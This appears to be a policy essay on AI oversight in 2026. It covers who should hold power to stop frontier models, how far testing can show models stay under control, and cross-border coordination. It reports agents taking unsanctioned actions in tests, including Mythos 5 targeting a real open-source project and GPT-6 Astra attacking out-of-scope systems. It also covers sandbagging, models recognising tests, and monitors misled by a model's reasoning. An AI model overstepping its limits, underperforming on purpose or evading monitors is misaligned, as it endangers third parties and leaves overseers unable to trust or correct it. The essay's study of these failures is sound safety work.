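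The companies would prefer clearer rules. OpenAI wrote that the government's access process shouldn't become "the long-term default", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Even on the day of the suspension, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe models, provided the process was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

### Who should hold the power to stop a model

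There are at least four candidates for this power, and each has a serious weakness.

| Body | Technical expertise | Access to secrets | Independence | Openness | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research institute | High, if well funded | Good | Limited, because it needs developers' goodwill and answers to ministers | Fairly good | Days or weeks to test a model |
| Separate regulator | Must hire or borrow it | Good, once staff have clearance | High, if the law protects its leaders and budget | Good | Days, or hours with emergency powers |
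| Intelligence agency | High on hacking, lower on how models behave | Best | Low, because it may want to use the model | Poor | Hours |
| Court | Low, so it relies on expert witnesses | Possible in closed hearings | High | Good, apart from closed hearings | Hours for urgent orders, months for a full case |

An institute like AISI understands the models best, but a power to ban them could cost it the cooperation that makes its tests useful.

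The US National Security Agency defends American computers and breaks into foreign ones, so a model that finds software flaws unusually well is both a danger for it to contain and a tool it might want. The Pentagon has been similarly divided. MeriTalk reports that it remained interested in Anthropic's Mythos while excluding the company from its contracts. An intelligence agency with both interests might keep a risky model for itself instead of stopping it, and outsiders would probably never find out.

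The AI Kill Switch Act would give the power to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which protects civilian networks and doesn't spy. CyberScoop reports that the agency could order leading developers to install ways of slowing or shutting down their systems, but doubts that a fix will be that simple. Ted Lieu, one of the bill's sponsors, also signed the letter to Lutnick. He wants the government to be able to stop a model because OpenAI's agents roamed the internet unchecked for four days, according to his office's *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026). This is consistent with his also wanting officials to explain themselves when they use such powers.

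Courts are independent, but judges tend to defer to the government on security. In April the Washington appeals court refused to block the Pentagon's ban while the case continued. It weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with the military's AI supply during a war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. The California court was more sceptical. Judge Lin made a preliminary ruling there within about three weeks of the designation, but her final decision took another five months.

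The case for a separate regulator draws on the history of nuclear power. From 1954 the US Atomic Energy Commission had to both promote civilian reactors and regulate their safety. Critics thought it neglected safety for the sake of growth. In 1974 Congress abolished it and divided its work between the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which took over safety regulation, and a new agency for energy research and nuclear weapons.

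The split removed the formal conflict, but after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential commission found that the new regulator still sometimes put the industry's convenience ahead of safety. Later critics, such as Nordhaus, complained instead that the regulator had become an obstacle to building anything. In 2024 Congress told it to change its mission statement to say that regulation should not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear power. Without a deadline in the law, a separate AI regulator could become a similar obstacle.

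The US has roughly the arrangement that Congress abandoned in 1974. The Commerce Department, which houses the institute that tests models and issued the order against Anthropic, also promotes American AI exports. Britain has moved AISI out of the department responsible for the technology industry, which helps a little, but the prime minister it now serves also wants economic growth.

A separate regulator, as the Commons committee proposed, seems best placed to hold the power, provided it doesn't work alone. The institute could test the model, intelligence agencies could report on who might misuse it, and a court could decide whether an order should last. But after a disaster, each body could blame the others. Meaningful human control requires someone identifiable to answer for the outcome, so the law should make the regulator clearly responsible for the decision.

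### If the power stays with companies

Supporters of state oversight reply that private control is no more accountable. Without state oversight, a few executives decide which models to release and what those models refuse to do. Voters can't remove these executives, and the public often learns about their decisions late. For example, when Anthropic released Fable 5, it initially hid from users when some of the model's limits were being applied. Fortune (2026) reports that the company admitted it had "made the wrong tradeoff" and apologised.

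The reply is right that companies need an outside check, but a company's power differs from a state's. Anthropic can restrict its own model but can't ban OpenAI's, and an unhappy customer can switch to a competitor. A government can block every model in its territory and prosecute anyone who disobeys.

The events of 2026 suggest that having several centres of power helps. A company refused to support mass surveillance, a court examined the government's reasons for punishing it, and public testers found flaws in products companies had thought safe. Much of this would be lost if a security agency took over frontier development, or if companies answered to nobody. The reply therefore supports giving a public body some power over developers, but it doesn't show that a security agency should hold it.

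### Safeguards on the power to stop

Most proposals for limiting the power use some combination of deadlines, narrow triggers, judicial orders, published reasons and oversight by legislators. British law already uses several of these in other fields. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a minister can issue an urgent surveillance warrant, but it lapses unless a judge approves it within three working days. Emergency regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lapse seven days after ministers lay them before Parliament unless both Houses approve them. The Intelligence and Security Committee, made up of MPs and peers, can examine secret material.

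Suppose rules like these had applied to the June order:

| Safeguard | Possible rule | Likely effect in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Judicial order | A judge must confirm the order within three working days | The government has to show its evidence by Wednesday 17 June |
| Deadline | The order ends after seven days unless officials justify renewing it | Officials have to make their case again by 19 June |
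| Narrow trigger | The model must be significantly more dangerous than those already available | The order probably fails, if Anthropic's comparison with other models was right |
| Published reasons | Officials publish a summary within a week | Other developers learn what to fix in their own models |
| Oversight by legislators | A committee with security clearance sees the full evidence | Members of Congress can check whether the government treated companies alike |

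Under these rules, the government could still have acted on 12 June, but it would have had to justify keeping the models offline, and the dispute might have ended a week or two earlier.

The narrow trigger is the hardest to get right. Comparing a new model with existing ones works for hacking, because officials can give them all the same task. It works less well for loss of control, because a model that tends to resist correction may be dangerous without having any unusual skill. A better trigger there might be evidence that the developer can no longer reliably monitor or stop the model. Publishing reasons also has limits, because a detailed account of a bypass would help attackers. Judges may also defer to secret evidence they don't feel able to question.

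These safeguards could also fail in a simpler way if a government that finds the new law too demanding goes back to an older one, as the Commerce Department did with export controls. To prevent this, the new law would have to make its own procedure the only way to suspend a model on safety grounds. Anthropic's draft bill attempts this by barring other federal agencies from ordering suspensions, but it wouldn't be easy to get a president to give up the older powers.

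## Whether testing can show that a model will stay under control

Whoever holds the power to stop a model needs evidence to act on, and most of it will come from tests. The break-even calculations for a testing mandate also depend heavily on how many dangerous models testers would catch. A hacking test has the fairly clear aim of finding out whether a model can do something. It is harder to test whether people will stay in control of a model, because that depends on what the model does without being asked and on whether anyone notices.

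### Three things a test can measure

Tests that bear on control measure one of three things:

- capability, meaning whether a model could escape its operator's computers or copy itself elsewhere;
- propensity, meaning how often it acts outside its instructions when it has the chance;
- safeguards, meaning whether monitoring and other barriers would catch and stop it.

People lose control of a model only if it can escape, tries to, and isn't stopped. In principle, a developer could base a claim of control on ruling out any one of these conditions. The simplest claim is that the model isn't capable enough, and in 2024 AISI published a template for making such "inability" arguments about hacking. Developers will no longer be able to make that argument as models improve, so a claim to control a very capable model needs evidence about whether it would try to escape and whether safeguards would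 stop it.

Suppose a model oversteps its instructions in one task in 1,000, could do serious harm in half of those cases, and gets past its monitor in a tenth of the potentially harmful ones. The chance of serious harm is then 1 in 20,000 per task, so a company that ran a million tasks a day would have 50 such cases daily. The real figure could be higher than an estimate based on separate tests, because a model that is good at breaking into computers is probably good at getting past monitors too.

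### Whether a model could escape or copy itself

AISI's main test of self-replication, RepliBench (2025), divides the process into stages: obtaining money and computing power, getting hold of the model's own parameters, installing a copy on new machines, and keeping the copy running. The best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding within ten attempts in 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, and in nine of the 20 when given the hardest versions. Models had trouble with identity checks and with keeping copies running.

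In December 2025, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* put the best success rate on its self-replication tests at about 60 per cent, up from about 5 per cent in 2023. AISI still thought models were unlikely to self-replicate in real conditions. One reason is that a model would have to complete every stage of the process. A model that succeeded at each of four stages 60 per cent of the time would complete all four only about 13 per cent of the time, although it would do better if it could keep retrying.

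A capability test is most informative when the model succeeds. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that a success shows the model can do at least that much. A failure does not show that the task is beyond the model, which might have succeeded with more time or better tools. AISI has found that an agent's measured ability changes when it is allowed to use more computing.

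AISI's hardest hacking test shows how quickly an upper bound on model capability can prove wrong. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December AISI announced that GPT-6.2 Astra had succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

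Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several limits of these results, including that nobody was defending the network and that it was smaller and simpler than most real ones. The results also concern only hacking, which is one of the skills a model would need to escape. Still, they make the inability argument hard to defend for the newest models, at least where containment depends on ordinary computer security.

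Testers also have to allow for a model that hides what it can do, which researchers call sandbagging. In an exercise AISI published in December 2025, one team trained some models to underperform, and a second team tried ten methods but could not reliably identify them. A model that cheats can instead look more capable than it is, and AISI has found cheating in all its hacking evaluations.

### The July 2026 test

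AISI's most striking evidence about propensity came from an exercise designed to measure capability. In late July 2026, it ran seven models through 122 runs to compare two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an agent has to find a protected piece of data. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, testers had switched off the developers' filters against hacking and given the agents open internet access to see the most the models could do. Neither condition is normal in a product on sale.

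In 112 of the runs, AISI found no actions outside the limits of the test. In the other ten, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. Most of these came from the Mythos episode described earlier, in which an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 made one long attempt to get malicious code into a real open-source project. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm. No agent tried to break out of AISI's secure environment.

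AISI thinks the agents did all this to complete the task. In some runs, an error in the prompt led them to believe that no permitted solution existed, which may have pushed them towards forbidden ones. But agents also overstepped in runs where they had the instructions they needed. OpenAI adds that the prompt listed the networks the agents could attack and several systems that were out of scope, but did not explain which uses of the internet were allowed. The test therefore measured how models behave when some of their limits are unstated, which is fairly common in ordinary work.

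AISI's supervision was inadequate before the agents did anything wrong. AISI had accepted open internet access with earlier, weaker models and, by its own account, didn't reconsider that decision quickly enough. It also had no monitoring designed to watch the runs as they happened. The unsanctioned behaviour began on 25 July, but AISI learned of it only about three days later, on the morning of 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. Staff then responded quickly, stopping every run and isolating the machines within an hour.

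AISI ended all related tests, cut off its own staff's access to the most capable models, and paused its highest-risk hacking evaluations. It also looked back through about 40,000 records of earlier tests for similar behaviour it might have missed, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. On 1 October, AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced that most testing could resume because it had made three changes:

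- Testers now have to justify giving agents internet access, and they control it more tightly.
- Monitors watch each evaluation as it runs and can block actions outside its scope.
- Designers assume that a capable model may overstep, and check that the task has a permitted solution.

The Zero Energy runs suggest that the first two changes have been adopted. AISI kept the models off the internet and monitored them separately to keep them within the test's limits, according to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*. But a configuration error initially gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended (Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*). AISI is among the world's most experienced testers, so other evaluators probably make such errors at least as often.

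### What ten runs in 122 can show

Ten runs in 122 is 8.2 per cent, but with so few runs, chance could have moved that figure a good deal. The 95 per cent interval, roughly the range of true rates that fit the result, is 4.5 to 14.4 per cent.

Even that range oversimplifies, because it treats the 122 runs as repeated trials of one model when they covered seven. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, spread over nine runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

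| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Rate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 11% to 35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.5% to 15% |
| The other five | 44 | 0 | 0% | Up to about 7% |
| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 4.5% to 14.4% |

The split does not establish that Mythos 5 is seven times as likely to overstep as Sol. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) notes that AISI did not present the split as a comparison and had not established that it tested the two models under matching conditions. The runs also weren't fully independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents found and reused accounts that agent had set up. If one run makes the next more likely to go wrong, the uncertainty is wider than the table suggests.

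The other five models recorded no failures, but they could still fail some of the time. If a model fails in a share p of runs, the chance that n independent runs all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5 per cent gives a p of about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. The upper limit on the failure rate, at 95 per cent confidence, is therefore almost 7 per cent after 44 clean runs, and would have been about 2.5 per cent after 122.

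Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 clean runs. The median cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy is $168, so these runs would cost about $5 million. A national institute could afford this for one model and one task, but ruling out a rate of 1 in a million would cost about $500 million. No number of clean runs on one task would show how the model behaves on a different one.

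### Anthropic's search through its own runs

In July 2026 Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 records of hacking tests in which it thought its Claude models might have been able to reach the internet. It found three incidents in which a model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems, or about one in 47,000 runs. At that rate, a test of 122 runs would have about a 0.3 per cent chance of catching such an incident.

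The figure is less reliable than it looks. One of the three incidents consisted of four runs that attacked the same target, so six runs went wrong, or one in 23,500. The search also missed a set of records, which Anthropic found in August while assembling records for the evaluator METR. That set contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records, of which an automated first pass selected 9.2 million for Claude to review. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

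The one in 47,000 figure and AISI's 8.2 per cent measure different things, so the large gap between them does not mean that either is wrong.

| | AISI's July test | Anthropic's review |
|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Open in every run, on purpose | Open by mistake, in an unknown share of runs |
| What the prompt said about it | Little about how to use it | That there was none |
| What counted | Any unsanctioned action, even a failed one | Unauthorised access to a real system |
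| Models | Seven, mostly recent | Claude models, over a longer period |
| Search | Software, then experts reading the records | Mostly AI agents |

The first row probably matters most. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) traces the internet access in its own incidents to a misconfigured test environment built by an outside company. Anthropic's rate therefore combines the chance that the environment was open with the chance that a model then misused it. If, to take an invented figure, the internet was open in only one run in 1,000, the six runs with misuse came out of about 141, a rate of 4 per cent, which is not far from AISI's. Nobody has published the real share of open runs, and the comparison depends heavily on it.

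Neither rate applies to ordinary use, where people don't usually tell a model to hack something. Anthropic thinks the behaviour is unlikely there, and its wider search supports that, provided the AI reviewer could recognise it.

### A simulated test of GPT-6 Astra

After July, AISI built a simulation that drew on the earlier incidents, so that it could look for the same behaviour without putting strangers at risk. It ran a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra in the simulation, again with the filters against hacking switched off. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed an unsanctioned attack on software outside the exercise in 29.2 per cent of runs. The rate was 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5.

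Those percentages would fit 14 and three runs out of 48. If AISI ran each model 48 times, the gap between Astra and Sol would be too large to explain by chance. GPT-5.5 had no such runs but could still have a true rate of about 6 per cent, so the difference between the two older models would be much less certain.

Clearer instructions helped but did not solve the problem. When AISI rewrote the prompt to say that only the listed, local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack on a simulated target elsewhere. It also often asked for permission first, which the older models never did. Asking is useful, but it is a safeguard only if a person answers. Here an automated reply told Astra to use its best judgement, and Astra sometimes took that as approval, even when it had written in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic.

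OpenAI says its tests show that Astra is less likely than Sol overall to break security and safety restrictions. AISI found the reverse in its scenario. Both may be right, because how likely a model is to break restrictions varies a lot with the situation. An average over many mild situations can hide the result from a severe one, and severe situations matter more for loss of control.

### Models that can tell a test from real life

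By AISI's own account, the main weakness of the Astra result is that the model may have noticed signs of the simulation and behaved differently because of them. A model's recognition that it is being tested is called evaluation awareness. The usual worry is that a model will behave well when it recognises a test and badly when it doesn't, but a model may also behave worse in a simulation because nothing there is real, as people do in video games. AISI's 29.2 per cent could therefore be too high or too low.

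Anthropic examined a related problem, in which a model mistakes the real world for a test. In the most serious of its incidents, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly described the environment as a simulation. To see how much that belief mattered, Anthropic restarted the model from points in the record and edited the evidence it saw. Clearer evidence that the environment was real did not meaningfully change the model's behavior until the evidence was unambiguous, when it stopped. Other copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same outputs without the earlier context were much more likely to read them as signs of a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model tended to interpret evidence in whatever way let it carry on.

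AISI reached a similar conclusion about its own incident. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that researchers edited the model's summary of its work so far to say that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The rate of attacks didn't fall. When asked whether going ahead would cause harm, the model often agreed that it would and then went ahead. A belief that it was all a game therefore doesn't fully explain the attacks, and asking a model what it believes isn't enough.

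These experiments are more encouraging about what testers can do after an incident. Anthropic replayed AISI's incident from one point in the record and found that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 per cent of runs, while three other models did so in between 0 and 13 per cent (Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*). Starting every model from the same point avoids the mismatched conditions of the July test. But testers can replay bad behaviour only after someone has discovered it. Anthropic concedes that its checks before release did not detect misalignment this severe, partly because it had never tried an exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality.

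It has since added such exercises. In one, Mythos 5 took severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time. Across the new tests, its successor Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 did so in roughly 30 per cent of cases. The newer models did harm only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated, so the tests don't show whether they would do the same in the real world.

Testers could try to make their simulations more convincing, but that will be difficult. In April 2026 AISI put an open-source agent inside a secure test environment and tried to conceal where it was. The agent worked out the institute's name, inferred the identity of one of its operators, and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research.

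*Personal Statement on AI Risk*, by an OpenAI researcher, takes this argument furthest. He expects models to understand their situation so well that they behave nicely in any trap testers set, and warns that "Models will increasingly seem aligned even when they are not." He thinks reassuring evidence may stop being trustworthy for models more capable than today's.

The 2026 tests don't support the strongest version of this claim, because Astra and Mythos 5 misbehaved in front of testers often enough to cause alarm. But his claim is mainly about future models, where it is harder to assess. If a later model passed every test, the result would fit both his claim and the view that the model was safe. To tell the two apart, researchers would need evidence that doesn't depend on the model's behavior, such as measurements of its internal workings. Anthropic tried some on Mythos 5, and they "weakly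 suggested" that its statements sometimes didn't match its internal state. These measurements are a start, but a regulator could hardly base a decision on them.

### Whether a model would be caught

Safeguard tests are less exposed to this problem. Testers can check whether a monitor works by instructing a model to misbehave and counting how often the monitor detects it. Recognizing the test gives the model no special reason to behave well, because it was told to misbehave, but it could still hide how good it is at avoiding detection.

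The results so far are mixed. Anthropic ran its monitors against the records of its first three incidents:

| Safeguard | Incidents it would have caught |
|---|---|
| New monitors that block actions as they happen | Reliably catch this behaviour |
| The hacking filters on its public model, Fable 5 | 3 of 3 |
| The filter on automatic actions in its coding product | 2 of 3 |
| New monitors that read the model's reasoning afterwards | All but the Mythos 5 incident |

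The miss in the last row is worrying because Mythos 5's reasoning persuaded the monitor, also an AI system, that the environment was simulated and nobody was being harmed. A monitor that relies on a model's own account of itself can fail when that account is biased. The successes may also slightly overstate how well the monitors work, because Anthropic built the newer ones after it knew about the incidents.

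OpenAI found that Astra and similar models could evade monitors that read their reasoning, mostly when testers told them to try. It hasn't seen signs that they hide complicated reasoning inside ordinary text, so the risk may be limited to simpler tasks for now. Still, these monitors are one of the few ways to see why a model acts as it does, and their weakness matters more as developers give models longer tasks with less supervision.

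Safeguards are also limited to a particular setting. A model that is well monitored on its developer's servers may have no monitor when someone else runs it after a theft or an open-weight release. Good test results for safeguards therefore support a claim about a company's use of a model, not about the model itself.

### Tests that come late, and models that change

Most official tests come after months of internal deployment, and a model could escape its operator's control during that time. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) accepts that risks now appear while developers are still building a model, and that progress has outpaced several of the practices for managing those risks.

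Testing earlier helps only if the tests are long enough. Anthropic introduced a 24-hour review before it let staff widely use its Mythos Preview model as an agent inside the company. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that the most worrying behaviour emerged only afterwards, in monitored internal use. A short review could hardly have found this behaviour, because it occurred in long tasks with network access. The runs behind Anthropic's four incidents each lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, so some could not have finished within a 24-hour review.

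IST concludes that testing before release is still necessary but can't be the main means of control. It wants developers to extend access in stages, monitor models in use, prepare for incidents, and seek new authorisation periodically. This approach seems right, and it would work equally well whether developers cooperate with an institute voluntarily or under a mandate. It would also be more work for both the institute and the developer than a single test.

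Test results also go out of date. GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September, and by 1 December AISI was reporting on GPT-6.2 Astra, which solved Zero Energy in about a third of the time. Even when the model stays the same, a customer can give it better tools, more computing time or access to new systems. In its early work on evaluations, AISI recommended testing at intervals and after any significant change. A mandate to test only new releases would miss many such changes, which supports the Commons committee's plan to reassess systems after any material change.

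### Whether a passed test gives false assurance

Sceptics conclude that testing for loss of control may do more harm than good. A minister who hears that a model has passed will worry less about it, and a company may relax its monitoring. If the test could never have found the danger, both are less careful without good reason. OpenAI accepts part of this argument. Six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), it added that not having observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

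Defenders of testing reply that it can reveal danger even when it can't prove safety. After the July incident, Narayan, the AI minister, told The Indian Express that identifying new behaviour of this kind was "exactly what AISI was set up to do". Without the July test and the Astra simulation, the public would know much less about how these models behave under pressure, and developers would have had less reason to change their training. But the July discovery was partly an accident, and a less open institute might have kept it secret.

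A failed test is usually more informative than a passed one, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose a model has a 5 per cent chance of having some dangerous tendency, and a test wrongly flags 5 per cent of harmless models. The test catches half of the dangerous models, or only a tenth if most of them recognise the test and behave well.

| Share of dangerous models the test catches | Chance of danger before the test | After a pass | After a failure |
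|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 5% | 2.7% | 34% |
| A tenth | 5% | 4.7% | 9.5% |

A failure on the better test raises the estimated probability of danger about sevenfold, while a pass only halves it. On the worse test, a failure nearly doubles the estimate and a pass barely changes it, so a pass is no reason to relax. The sceptics are therefore right that a pass offers limited reassurance, and it will offer less if evaluation awareness grows. But they haven't shown that testing should stop, because a failure is informative even on the worse test.

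Nobody knows which row is closer to the truth for current models. AISI describes spotting new kinds of failure as "an urgent and open technical question". An institute could make some progress by keeping a few tests secret, having one team plant flaws in a model for another team to find, and checking whether models that passed later caused incidents.

### What a result can justify

A bad result can justify holding a model back until the developer has explained and fixed what testers found, even if the behaviour appeared in only a few runs. A serious failure in 1% of runs is far too common for a product that millions of people use. But the decision should take account of the test conditions. AISI did its July runs with the filters off, so they were good evidence for keeping the unfiltered model away from the open internet, but weaker evidence for withdrawing a filtered one.

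Mixed results are likely to be the most common, and officials can best respond to them by setting conditions. If a model oversteps when its limits are vague, they could require the developer to restrict the model's internet access, have a person answer its requests for permission, and use monitors that can block an action before it takes effect. Ollie Whitehouse, the National Cyber Security Centre's technology chief, drew the lesson about blocking actions from AISI's incident, warning that detecting trouble only afterwards "will not be enough" (Muncaster, 2026, *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*).

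A good result justifies much less. It can support wider access in stages, with monitoring that continues after release, but it can't support a guarantee that a model will stay under control, which is how the public would tend to read a licence. A regulator could avoid this misreading by publishing its findings instead of a verdict. For example, it might report that testers saw no unsanctioned action in 500 runs of a named version with stated tools and safeguards. By the rule of three, that result is compatible with a failure in up to one run in 167. Permission to release the model could lapse after six months, or sooner if the developer changed the model or gave it more freedom to act.

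## Whether national institutes can manage a risk that crosses borders

On 25 May 2026 the Australian and British institutes agreed to share information about what frontier models can do, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*. The next month an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government health portal. The agreement could hardly have prevented the breach, because it gave neither institute a right to know what an American company was running on its own computers. Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese raised the breach at the United Nations in September, according to the Armenian news site mitk.am.

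A model can do harm in any country it can reach over the internet, including countries where nobody sells it. An institute can examine a closed model only if the developer agrees and, as AISI found in September, the developer's government doesn't object. This limit matters less to the US than to other countries. ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) reports that five US companies control about 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power. An American testing mandate would cover most of the leading developers, while the same law in Britain or Australia would bind them only as a condition of selling there.

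### How much time a national test can buy

Even an American mandate could not keep a dangerous ability from spreading for long. In 2026 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months. AISI's July comparison put the gap at four to seven months on hacking tasks. If officials block a closed model because it is too good at hacking, anyone may be able to download a model with similar skills later the same year.

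Testers can get more time by starting earlier. The table assumes that the gap stays the same and starts at the closed model's planned release.

| When testers first see the closed model | Time until open-weight models catch up in general | On hacking tasks |
|---|---|---|
| On the release date | 4 months | 4 to 7 months |
| 30 days before | 5 months | 5 to 8 months |
| 3 months before, during internal deployment | 7 months | 7 to 10 months |

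Five months is long enough to repair known software flaws and warn other countries, but too short for much new science, since AISI took five months just to build its Zero Energy test.

The gap could also change. If open-weight developers rely on distillation, holding a closed model back would slow them down too. But if someone stole the model's parameters and published them, the gap would be zero.

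Both estimates concern what models can do, so they don't show how soon an open-weight model would be as likely as Mythos 5 to escape its operator's control. A model that matched it at hacking might overstep its instructions more often or less often, and the person running it might not monitor it at all. An institute would have to test the new model separately, after its release.

A mandate that covers only domestic developers is a poor permanent barrier, and it could drive customers towards models it doesn't cover. The Indian Express's *US urges G20 to adopt lighter AI regulation* reports that Chinese open-weight models are already gaining ground with American companies.

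The case for a domestic mandate is stronger for loss of control. The first system to escape human control will probably be among the most capable in the world, and it may well escape from its developer's computers. A country that hosts such a developer can do a lot to reduce this risk by itself, provided the mandate covers internal deployment. Countries without such a developer have to rely on other governments.

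### What the network of institutes can do

Ten members, including the US, the UK, Japan and the European Union, formed a network of institutes in November 2024. In December 2025 they made Britain its coordinator and dropped "safety" from its name. It is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

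The network's joint tests have mostly produced lessons about testing. In the first, in November 2024, institutes tested Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 model on general knowledge, its tendency to make up answers, and its performance in several languages. They found that small differences in method could change the results. In 2025 several institutes tested agents, looking at fraud, leaks of sensitive information and hacking, again mainly to improve their methods.

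This work is slow but necessary, because countries can't accept each other's results until they measure the same thing in the same way. But it gives no one power over a model's release.

Britain has also made closer agreements with individual countries. Under an October 2026 agreement with Canada, the two governments will work on compatible standards, explore coordinated evaluations and share sensitive reports through the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *UK-Canada Renewed AI Security Partnership*. A country with a small institute could learn much from such an agreement.

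But sharing information doesn't give the institutes any new access to models. If the US government delays AISI's tests of an American model, any findings AISI shares with Canada or Australia will also be late. China isn't a member of the network, so the arrangement doesn't cover its closed models.

### Deterrence between states

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect states to restrain one another through threats. They argue that if one country made an aggressive bid for AI dominance, its rivals would sabotage the project, with anything from a covert cyberattack on a training run to a missile strike on a data centre. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with the mutual assured destruction that discouraged nuclear war.

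The argument applies whether or not the country could control the system it built. Losing control would endanger every state, and keeping control could let the country dominate the others. Rivals would have a reason to stop the project either way, and the country, knowing this, might not start it.

Hendrycks and his co-authors accept that this could go badly wrong without preparation. They want states to say in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see enough of what happens inside them. They think states are already close to this situation.

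A simple calculation shows how good the sabotage would have to be. Let G be what a country gains if its project succeeds, K what it loses if a rival wrecks the project, and q the chance that a rival finds and wrecks it in time. The threat works only if

q × K > (1 − q) × G

so q has to be greater than G ÷ (G + K). If the prize is worth four times the loss, rivals have to succeed more than 80 per cent of the time. A government that believes superintelligence would win it everything will set G very high, and then even excellent spies might not deter it.

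Loss of control is particularly hard to deter. The threat of sabotage can influence a government's decision to take a risk, but control might fail in an ordinary commercial project that no government saw as a bid for dominance. Rivals would also have to recognise the danger in time, and even OpenAI took about a week to work out what its own agents had done to Hugging Face. Sabotage is no use against an open-weight model that thousands of people have already copied.

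Deterrence might still make governments more careful with their largest projects. National institutes could help by working out which signs distinguish a dangerous project from a routine one. But if a government used an institute's findings to choose targets, foreign developers would have good reason to keep the institute's testers out.

### The US–China channel

Talks between governments are less dangerous than sabotage. On 25 September, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the US announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue, with the next exchange due by November. The US calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), while China called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement, according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*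 (2026).

The obvious model for managing a cross-border risk is the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. It gave each side a way to explain an accident before the other mistook it for an attack, though it didn't reduce the number of weapons. An AI agent that broke into a foreign government's network could easily cause a similar misunderstanding.

The channel can work only as fast as companies inform their governments. If an agent built by an American company attacked a Chinese hospital, the White House could reassure Beijing only after the company had found out and told officials. The channel would therefore be more useful if both countries required their developers to report incidents quickly.

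Extending the channel from emergencies to testing will be much harder. The US still keeps its most advanced chips from Chinese companies. Chinese state media have accused Washington of using safety limits to assert control over AI, according to Business Standard's *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech*. Beijing would probably view a request to inspect its models similarly.

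### The Manchester Compact

Burnham hopes to bring both countries into a wider agreement. Britain takes over the G20 presidency for 2027, and he wants leaders to agree a "Manchester Compact" at their summit on 27–28 November. The compact would be based on the four principles he gave MPs, which 10 Downing Street calls guardrails. Britain would find it difficult to check any of them without help from other governments.

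| Guardrail | What Britain could do alone | What it would need from others |
|---|---|---|
| AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in | Test models that developers share or publish | Oversight of models in internal use abroad |
| Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents | Require reports from companies that operate in Britain | Enforcement by the developer's own government |
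| Independent experts can check how developers manage risks | Offer AISI's staff and methods | Access to American and Chinese models |
| AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors | Prosecute misuse in Britain | Limits on releasing dangerous open-weight models |

The technical detail is supposed to come from AISI's draft standards, which are due before the G20 leaders meet in Miami later in December. The standards had not been published when Downing Street described the plan on 1 December, so it is too early to say whether they would require anything careful developers don't already do.

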